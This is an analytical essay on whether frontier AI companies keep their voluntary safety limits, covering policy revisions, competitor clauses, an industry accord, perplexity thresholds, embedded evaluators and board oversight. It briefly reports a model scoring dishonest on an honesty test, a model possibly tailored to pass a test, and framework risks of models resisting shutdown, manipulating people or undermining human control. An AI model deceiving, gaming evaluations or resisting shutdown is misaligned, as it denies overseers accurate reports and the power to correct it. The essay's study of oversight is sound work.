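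Gallagher reports that a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which was dishonest 71.9% of the time. xAI said the honesty limit didn't apply because the model was for writing code, but the limit covers "system deployment" and doesn't mention an exception for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI may have trained it to be more honest in order to pass, which would mean that the limit had some effect. xAI may also have tailored the model to the test, much as EU governments that missed their budget targets tended to settle near the margin the rules allowed.

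xAI (2025) kept both numbers in a revision of December that year. They had gone by the version of 30 June 2026, in which xAI (2026) says only that it will go ahead with a model if it judges the risks to be "acceptable". The new policy is broader in some ways. It applies this judgment to developing a model as well as releasing it, and it takes cyberattacks more seriously. The earlier versions said that xAI's models were worse at hacking than a human professional, while the new one acknowledges that the most capable models can already help attackers. This may be a better description of the risks. But it is hard to see how anyone could catch xAI breaking it.

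Nine days after the new policy took effect, xAI, by then part of SpaceX, launched Grok 4.5. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) reported that the model came without a model card. If so, the public couldn't see whether it would have met the old limits. In September, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026), the company said Grok 4.7 had new safeguards and had set records on two tests of refusing harmful requests in biology and cybersecurity. So xAI's safeguards may have improved while its commitments got weaker, as happened at OpenAI.

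Meta's limit was of little use before the company dropped it. In February 2025, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model that reached its "critical" threshold if it couldn't reduce the risk. But a model counted only if it would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so Meta's might not have qualified if a rival had already released one that was just as dangerous. The Future of Life Institute says Meta has since published a fuller framework, with more detail on how a model could cause harm and new provisions on losing control of AI. The institute raised Meta's overall grade from D to D+, but it also counts Meta among the four companies that weakened or dropped their promises to pause. It says some of the four cited conditions about what their competitors do.

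Like Anthropic, Meta apparently loosened its promise to stop before it ever had to stop. Nearly all of these companies loosened their rules for stopping while making other parts of their policies longer and more detailed. Changing a rule before it matters can be a sign of honest learning, but if the companies were simply correcting mistakes, at least one of them should have found that its rule for stopping was too weak.

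Google's revisions are the most mixed. It has revised its framework three times since May 2024, and many of the changes made it stricter. The September 2025 version added the risks of a model resisting shutdown or becoming very good at manipulating people, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The latest version adds lower thresholds so that Google starts managing some risks earlier. It also recommends stronger security against insiders and well-funded criminals, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, whereas Anthropic weakened its own insider standard in 2025.

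Google doesn't have to follow its own security recommendation for a model if it judges that it already protects the model as well as other companies protect similar ones. Google argues that some protections do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless wants Google to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing.

### Promises that cost something to keep

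The clearest case of a company losing business to keep a limit involved restrictions on use rather than thresholds. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of its concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, and lost the contract. It kept the limit even though the Pentagon is a very powerful customer and the company could have given way by rewriting a few lines of its terms.

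Anthropic kept its promise even though doing so hurt the company, but the promise was narrow and still allowed much that many people would have expected it to rule out. The Future of Life Institute describes an attack that reportedly killed around 120 children during the American campaign against Iran. Amodei said that he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that this use didn't cross the company's limits because a person had made the final decision.

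Companies have also held back products. In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in software that nearly everyone uses. It released a successor to the public only in June, with added safeguards. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public in September. Both companies gave up sales for a while, as OpenAI did with Astra.

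These decisions show that the companies are sometimes willing to wait, but it is less clear that their policies made them do so. A company whose model helped criminals attack web browsers could expect lawsuits and angry governments whatever its policy said, and calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity. Argon may still be an example of Google's framework working as intended, but to be sure, one would have to know whether anyone at Google wanted to release the model sooner and lost the argument because of the framework.

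Some companies have also taken on new obligations. Microsoft's policy had no threshold for losing control of a model in METR's December 2025 survey, but its February *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes one. A threshold barely constrains a company until a model approaches it, so adding one is weaker evidence than losing a contract.

### Why kept promises leave so little trace

A list of cases like these is bound to overrepresent failures. When a company rewrites a limit, anyone can compare the old and new texts, and reporters write about the difference, but outsiders wouldn't notice if a limit led a manager to hire a security team a year early.

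Suppose twenty companies each have a limit like Alder's. At twelve of them, people take the limit seriously, the safeguards are ready in time, and the launch goes ahead as planned. At five, no model gets near the threshold. The remaining three rewrite their limits just before a launch, and all three make the news. The limit worked at twelve of the fifteen companies where it mattered, but anyone relying on the news would know of only three limits, all of which failed.

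Watchdogs do useful work, but they make the imbalance worse. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees*, for example, collects broken promises and inconsistent statements by AI companies. A matching list of dangerous projects that companies dropped would be much harder to compile, because the companies may never have told anyone about them.

But outsiders may also never learn of some failures, such as when a company skips a test on a model it uses only internally. Companies have an incentive to publicise their restraint and keep quiet about their lapses. The true record may therefore be no better than the visible one.

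Looking at promises that many companies made together and that fell due at the same time reduces the problem, because an observer knows in advance where to look. This is the main strength of the two government schemes. Twelve of twenty companies had published something by the month after the Seoul deadline, and the average score on the White House commitments was 53%. These results are better than those in the individual cases, but they mostly concern publishing documents and adopting practices that are fairly easy to adopt. They are weak evidence of whether a company would stop work on a valuable model.

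If a company removes a limit and soon starts doing what it forbade, the limit was probably restraining the company. Google promised in 2018, after its employees protested, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford notes that critics saw a 2021 cloud contract with Israel as a step away from that promise, and that Google dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition and world politics. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta used to ban military uses of their AI, gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026, and now seek defence work.

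The companies probably lost some contracts because of these bans, even though there was never a news story about a contract that Google didn't bid for. The evidence isn't conclusive, because military demand for AI was growing at the same time and public attitudes may have changed. Still, it suggests that a limit can restrain a company for years before the company abandons it, so judging the bans only by the final decision would overlook their earlier effect.

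## Can rival companies hold one another to a limit?

The reason AI companies give most often for relaxing a safety limit is that their rivals might not keep to one. That reason would disappear if every leading company made the same promise and trusted the others to keep it. Some companies have written conditions about their rivals into their policies, and in the autumn of 2026 several of them called for limits that would apply to everyone.

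### How competitor clauses work

A competitor clause makes a company's limit depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, starts from full safeguards and lets the company lower them, though never to the level of a careless rival. The appendix to Anthropic's version 3.0 starts from weaker safeguards, which the company will strengthen mainly if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

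The difference matters most when a company isn't sure what its rivals are doing, which will often be the case because companies reveal little about their unreleased models. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards up until it confirms that a rival is being careless, whereas Anthropic can leave its safeguards where they are until it has good evidence that its rivals are being careful.

A competitor clause can also lead staff to prepare less, even at a company that uses it honestly. In the earlier example, Alder's managers hired a safeguards team only if they thought the chance of enforcement was above one-third. Suppose Alder's limit lapses if a careless rival launches first, and the managers put the chance of that at 70%. The chance of enforcement is then at most 30%, so they don't hire the team. OpenAI's clause reduces preparation less, because staying more protective than a rival still takes some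 preparation.

### A two-company example

Suppose Alder has one rival, Birch, and both have strong safeguards. The table shows what each would earn in a month, in millions of dollars. (These numbers are also invented.)

| | Birch keeps its safeguards | Birch relaxes them |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps its safeguards** | 10 each | Alder 4, Birch 14 |
| **Alder relaxes them** | Alder 14, Birch 4 | 7 each |

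A company that relaxes its safety limit while its rival keeps to one launches faster and takes customers from that rival. If both relax their limits, neither gains customers, and both have to pay for the accidents that follow.

If Birch promises to keep its safeguards for a year whatever Alder does, Alder can earn 168 by relaxing its own and only 120 by keeping them, so it relaxes. Now suppose Birch has a competitor clause. If Alder relaxed, Birch would notice within two months and relax too. Relaxing would then earn Alder 14 a month for two months and 7 a month for the other ten, or 98 in total, so it does better to keep its safeguards.

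This works only if Birch notices quickly. If Birch took six months to notice, Alder would earn 126 by relaxing its limit and 120 by holding back. Alder would earn the same either way if Birch took a little over five months.

The same clause can also release both companies by mistake. Suppose neither company would restore its safeguards after relaxing them, and Birch hears a rumour that Alder has relaxed. If the rumour is true, Birch will earn 84 over the year by relaxing and 48 by holding back. If it is false, Birch will earn 98 by relaxing, because Alder will notice and follow, and 120 by holding back. Relaxing therefore earns Birch 36 more if the rumour is true and 22 less if it is false, so Birch relaxes if it thinks the rumour is more than 38% likely to be true. If the rumour was false, Alder then sees Birch relax and does the same.

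OpenAI's clause guards against this by requiring confirmation, but the longer confirmation takes, the more a rival can gain by moving first.

If both companies had a clause like Anthropic's appendix, each would start out earning 7 a month and would strengthen its safeguards once the other had. Alder would earn 84 over the year if neither company moved. If Alder went first, it would earn 108 if Birch followed after two months, but only 48 if Birch never followed. Alder should therefore go first only if it is more than 60% sure that Birch will follow. An agreement to strengthen safeguards on the same day would remove the risk of going first.

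All this assumes that the companies themselves are better off when both are careful. If outsiders suffered most of the harm, each company might earn 11 a month when both were careless, and neither would want an agreement to be careful. Mutual commitment can remove the pressure rivals put on each other, but it doesn't give them a reason to protect outsiders.

### What happens when companies can punish cheats

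*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two companies compete to finish a powerful AI system and win a large prize. The companies can promise each other to be careful. A careful company pays for precautions at every step. Skipping them saves that money and, in most of the examples, makes a company 1.5 times as fast, but it also risks a disaster in which the company loses everything.

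Two companies share the prize whether both are careful or both are careless, but careless companies reach it sooner. If they avoid disaster, the prize is therefore worth 1.5 times as much to them per unit of time. A one-third chance of disaster cancels this advantage, because 1.5 × ⅔ = 1. If the chance is higher, the two would do better if both were careful.

But a careless company can beat a careful one to the whole prize. If the prize is worth 1 for each unit of time at the careful speed, a careful company gets 0.5 against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. A careless company gets 1.5 and 0.75 if it avoids disaster. Carelessness therefore tends to spread until the chance of avoiding disaster is so low that

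(1.5 + 0.75) × chance of avoiding disaster < 0.5

This is true when the chance of disaster is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, both companies would be better off careful, but they end up careless. These figures assume that careless companies move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. If they move s times as fast, the range runs from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s).

Han and colleagues then let companies make an agreement before the race. The agreement takes effect only if both companies join. They simulate 100 players who tend to copy whichever of five strategies is earning the most.

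| Strategy | Joins the agreement? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Careful if the rival joins too, otherwise careless; punishes cheats |
| Free-rider | Yes | The same, but leaves the punishing to others |
| Cheat | Yes | Always careless |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always careless |
| Independent | No | Always careful |

A company that has kept the agreement can punish a cheater by slowing it down, but doing so also slows the company itself. An outside institution such as the European Union can punish the cheater instead, without slowing the companies that kept the agreement. Neither punishes a company that never joined.

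The agreement does better than no rule when the risk is in the middle range. Most companies in that range are careless without a rule, but under the agreement punishers become the most common type in the lower part of the range and independents in the upper part.

Whether an agreement works better than a blanket rule, which punishes all careless companies, even those that promised nothing, depends on the risk and the punishment. When the risk is low and punishment is severe and takes few resources, a blanket rule makes companies more careful than is good for them, while an agreement doesn't punish companies that openly take risks. When the risk is moderate and punishing a cheat takes a lot of resources, companies are often careless under a blanket rule. They are careless less often under an agreement, because its members are careless towards companies that stay out, so companies gain little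 by staying out. When the risk is high, companies are careful under either arrangement.

The results are similar when an institution punishes cheats, though a weak penalty works less well in the middle range. If companies punish one another and doing so costs them too much, some cheats survive.

The model leaves out harm to the public. A careless company loses only its own winnings in a disaster, which is why two companies can be "better off" accepting a 30% chance of disaster. If a disaster could kill people who had no part in the race, open risk-taking would be acceptable over a much smaller range, and the case for a blanket rule would be much stronger.

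In the model, companies can also slow down a rival that cheats, which no AI company can do. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation instead, but Anthropic lost little when it withdrew its promise to pause. Companies in the model also choose whether to join the agreement before the race begins, whereas an AI company can revise its policy halfway through and start openly taking risks just before the limit would have restricted it.

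### From an essay to an accord

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the leading companies work out a coordinated way to pause, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). By the end of July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman thought companies might have to pace AI development so that society had time to adapt. (A prisoner's dilemma is a situation like Alder and Birch's, where each side gains by letting the other down, although both would do better by cooperating.)

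Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) sets out a three-step plan. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

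The other leading companies responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed an hour and a half later, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the general direction that evening but said the details needed work. Their support was surprising, especially from Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but endorsing an essay requires very little of a CEO.

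The essay's one firm promise was that Anthropic would admit evaluators, who could see whether the company was keeping to its safety practices. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. Anthropic's evaluators could report a breach, but there would be no fine.

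David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they were only trying to shape regulation in their own favour. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model. That partly answers his challenge, but no rival had agreed to match the delay.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it creates no legally binding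 rules.

The accord brought in Meta and xAI, whose own policies are among the weaker ones. But it deals with how companies check their work and doesn't set a level of capability at which they must stop, so two signatories could comply and still race each other as fast as they liked.

### A standards body for the industry

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that the talks began before September and grew out of a July essay by Hassabis. He had proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers.

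That authority is a private organisation, but it can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and the law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong to it. A voluntary AI body would have much less power. It could announce that a model had failed its tests, which would embarrass the company and might worry its customers, but the company could then leave the body.

Musk suggested that companies test one another's models before release, and wanted to include three or four leading Chinese companies. Rivals would have the skill to find faults and good reason to look for them, but also reason to exaggerate what they found. A company also might not want to show competitors its best unreleased model.

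Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, told Rubio-Licht that testers can't change what companies do without agreed ways of measuring risk, a requirement to fix the problems testers find, and clear responsibility for fixing them. As reported in September, the talks had not yet led any company to promise to hold back a model that failed.

### Two proposals on the same day

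On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal that went further. Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most capable models.

The speed limit is the 60-to-90-day wait mentioned earlier, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. A waiting period suits a mutual agreement fairly well, because companies don't have to agree on how dangerous a model is. An inspector would need to know when training finished and when researchers began using the model, and would need a ruling on whether the model counted as an advance.

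But all of this happens inside the company, so outsiders wouldn't know about a breach unless an evaluator or employee told them. If Anthropic used a model on day ten, it would face embarrassment but no particular penalty. The proposed law could add one, but until it passes, OpenAI and Google have no obligation to wait.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues instead for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) describes the proposal's two main principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

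Altman and Brockman wrote in a post that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading company should be willing to say the same. They also want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But OpenAI hasn't yet made a promise specific enough to break. As Constantin points out, the post doesn't give a figure for that threshold, name anyone to check compliance, or set a consequence for a breach.

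### Perplexity as a shared measure

Rival companies need a common measure to set a common limit, and OpenAI suggests perplexity. Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, giving a probability to each possible token. Perplexity measures how well a model does this, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, which is equivalent to choosing between four equally likely options.

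Researchers usually report the logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

where N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next.

Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, although they help competitors judge the company's progress. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If the scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the probability a model typically gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

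A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because perplexity also reflects improvements in how efficiently companies use that power. An employee of METR, speaking personally, made this point in comments that Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to build limits around.

The main weakness of a limit on perplexity is that it covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although they were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length before answering. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

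Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, so that the logarithms add up to 300 for both, ignoring the minus sign. If one model divides the page into 300 tokens and the other into 400, their scores per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem. But companies train on different material, and a model does better on text that resembles its training material.

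Mowshowitz thinks tracking each company's own models over time would be fine at first, and would show whether progress was speeding up. Such tracking wouldn't be enough for a mutual limit, because each company could suspect that its rival had an easier target. The threshold is also hard to set. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A perplexity limit could still usefully trigger further tests, much as Anthropic once used effective compute.

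### Seeing a breach in time

In the Alder example, an agreement held if each company could detect a breach within about five months. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so real companies would probably have to detect one within weeks. Companies can see a rival's releases immediately, but they can't see how it uses a model internally.

Evaluators could help even if they had no power to punish anyone. An evaluator working inside both Alder and Birch could tell Birch that the rumour about Alder was false without revealing any of Alder's secrets. That would remove Birch's reason to relax. The evaluator would have to be quick and Birch would have to trust it, but it wouldn't have to remove all doubt. If it lowered Birch's estimate of the chance that the rumour was true from 50% to 30%, Birch would keep its safeguards.

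### Whether competition law allows it

American antitrust law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, because customers then tend to get less and pay higher prices. An agreement to delay better AI models could look very similar. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic suggested in June. Amodei also accepts in his September essay that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

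In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a few companies with permission to slow down together could also use it to save money and keep out newcomers. A government could reduce this danger by approving and supervising a specific limit instead of granting a general exemption.

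The law is less of an obstacle to steps that companies take separately, since each can delay its own model or publish a competitor clause without making an agreement with a rival. That may be one reason to improve these clauses while the companies wait for permission to do more. For example, a company could state what evidence would convince it that a rival was keeping to a limit, and promise to match the rival's safeguards within a month of getting that evidence.

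### Companies outside the agreement

The more the members of an agreement hold back, the more an outsider can gain. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, has this problem. When its members cut production to raise the price, producers outside the group also earn more. In *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) argues that technology executives are too competitive for such an agreement, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg certainly does not want to join one.

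But an agreement only needs to include the companies close enough to catch up. If the nearest outsider is six months behind, the members can take two months to improve their safeguards and still lead by four. If they do this for each new generation of models and the outsider never slows down, they will lose their lead after three generations. The lead would last longer if the outsider depended on copying the leaders' methods, because it would have less to copy when they paused.

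In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme of this kind in which companies pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. This would use up less of the lead than delaying every model by a fixed period, because companies would wait only after finding a problem. It would also give each company another reason to hope that its model passes.

Chinese developers are the hardest outsiders to deal with, because American law can't make them join. Amodei wrote in September that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those in authoritarian countries. If they slowed down more, he argued, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

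Amodei wants to protect America's lead with export controls while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Mowshowitz, who criticizes much else in Amodei's plan, agrees that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help in an emergency, but it wouldn't show either side whether the other was keeping to a limit.

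AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's long-term plan puts international coordination first. Starting domestically would at least let companies and inspectors find out which limits they can check. But if the limit lasts only as long as the American lead, its strength depends on how large people think that lead is. The companies are well placed to estimate the lead, but they have the most to gain from concluding that it is nearly gone.

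## Can evaluators, boards or money at stake make a limit costly to break?

A company can make its own limit harder to break without a law or its rivals' agreement. It can let outsiders watch, give the final decision to someone who doesn't gain from a launch, protect staff who speak up, or put up money that it will lose if it breaks the limit. In the Alder example, these steps would change the chance that anyone notices a breach, the size of the penalty, the loss from stopping, or who decides.

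### What detection is worth

So far, Alder could be sure people would notice if it went ahead unready. Suppose they would notice only half the time. A penalty of 90 then averages 45. Alder still hires its safeguards team, because 45 is above 35, but it won't stop, because that would take an average penalty of at least 85. With a penalty of 90, the chance of detection has to be above 39% for Alder to prepare and above 94% for it to stop.

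Embedded evaluators could raise the chance of detection a good deal. But Alder's penalty in the original example was only 10, and even certain detection wouldn't increase it. Evaluators therefore help only if somebody reacts to what they report. Customers and regulators may take a trusted outsider's report more seriously than a rumour, in which case evaluators also raise the penalty. Anthropic's announcement to investors in November, soon after METR published its doubts, may be an example.

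Evaluators also need a limit that is clear enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies seldom make safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. An evaluator could easily find out whether Alder gave its experts thirty days, but would find it much harder to establish whether OpenAI had "sufficiently minimized" a risk.

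### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow evaluators to do

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the terms under which six METR staff now have access at the company similar to an employee's. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and have weaker rights to publish.

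METR's previous terms were worse. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing.

Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too, in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, introduced four assessors with narrower jobs:

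- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, choosing its own priorities within the access it has.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine people's control over them.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.
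- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Only what OpenAI agrees each assessment needs |
| Publication | METR publishes, with no veto | They publish, but OpenAI can ask for delays, and Transluce can't report results on internal-only models |
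| Redaction | Narrow, and METR can say if it affected the findings | Confidential information, and at least Apollo and Transluce can say if it affected theirs |
| Power to stop training or a release | None | None |

The ban on reporting results from internal-only models is a serious gap, because a company would breach a limit on development before releasing the model to the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes two partial remedies. Transluce can publish which of its access requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent.

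Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. OpenAI is right about the lack of standards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) makes the same point and adds that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation. Even without standards, though, Anthropic offered METR more access than OpenAI is giving its assessors.

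Redactions limit how much outsiders can learn from METR's access to Anthropic. For its November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. A committee of the British Parliament then asked about the redactions in METR's related report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's most important threshold concerns this speed-up. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the missing information because it could help other developers speed up their own work. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

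The most basic objection is that evaluators stay only as long as the company wants them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that its friendships with people at the companies would disqualify a financial auditor. The paper is right about authority, but METR's conduct since then is fairly reassuring about its independence, because it publicly questioned Anthropic's judgment on an important threshold within weeks of getting better access. Money could become a bigger problem than friendship. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. But Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least a billion dollars in evaluation over five years, which gives Accenture a reason to stay on good terms with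 Anthropic.

### Who can refuse a waiver

An evaluator can report that Alder is unready, but someone with authority has to stop it. Alder's executives go ahead because they count only the company's own costs. A director who also counted the harm to outsiders would stop, even with the same penalty.

Anthropic has tried to appoint directors of this kind through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, who used to run the Federal Reserve, and the trust's chair, Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Apart from the powers over risk reports and reviewers mentioned earlier, it can refuse a waiver only indirectly, by choosing directors who would refuse it or replacing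 those who granted it.

The trust's majority on the board can also be weaker than it sounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board a few weeks before the share sale, when the trust had filled only three of its four seats. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including the chief executive, Amodei, who could break a tie. He and the other two could therefore have approved a waiver against the wishes of all three directors the trust had chosen.

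Removing the trustees looks difficult, but outsiders can't tell how difficult because the trust agreement isn't public. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Under the rules in force in October, the trust's special share couldn't be turned into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. But loops presumes that the agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

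Anthropic's seven co-founders control most other shareholder votes. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the voting power. If most of them can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

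Anthropic can pause more easily because impatient investors can't vote the founders out, but investors who want more caution can't punish the founders for waiving a safety limit either. The founders would lose some of their own money in a long pause. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their holding. If a pause cut the share price by 10%, each would lose about $400 million from the part they plan to keep. That loss would still matter, though it is a much smaller share of their wealth than most people's pay is of theirs.

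KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that after Anthropic's founders leave and their special share disappears, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms. A hostile buyer would then need longer to replace directors who were defending a limit, but the arrangement would protect directors who had abandoned one just as well. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee that nominates directors.

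OpenAI has a safety committee with more direct power to block a release. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand more safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own policy would allow it. OpenAI can't rewrite that agreement by itself, so the committee's power is harder to undo than anything in the company's safety policy.

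But mostly the same people run both organisations. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine would have to enforce a limit against a company they help to run. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline in the agreement for adding such a director.

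A board's formal power can fail, as it did at OpenAI. In November 2023, the company's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 90% of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring him back and replace most of the directors who had dismissed him. The dispute wasn't about a safety threshold, but directors who consider blocking a valuable launch will remember it.

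### Staff who know about a breach

Hiding a breach from the people who build a model is hard. Suppose 200 Alder employees, about the number at Anthropic who see its full risk reports, know that Alder is about to go ahead unready. If each has a 1% chance of telling an outsider, and they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance that anyone tells falls to 18%. With a penalty of 90, Alder would prepare at an 87% chance of detection but not at 18%.

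Companies already have some protections of this kind. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the complaint was about that officer. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. An internal report can get a mistake corrected quickly, but it does little about a waiver that the leadership has already approved.

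Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. The episode suggests that AI companies can attach a large financial penalty to a promise when they want to.

Staff could also tell an embedded evaluator, who would understand the technical details and could check them. Anthropic says embedded evaluators should be able to speak to employees directly. NPR reports that if OpenAI employees who aren't on an approved list contact Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, though Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something.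 OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to more people, but contacting Apollo is a poor option for anyone afraid of being identified.

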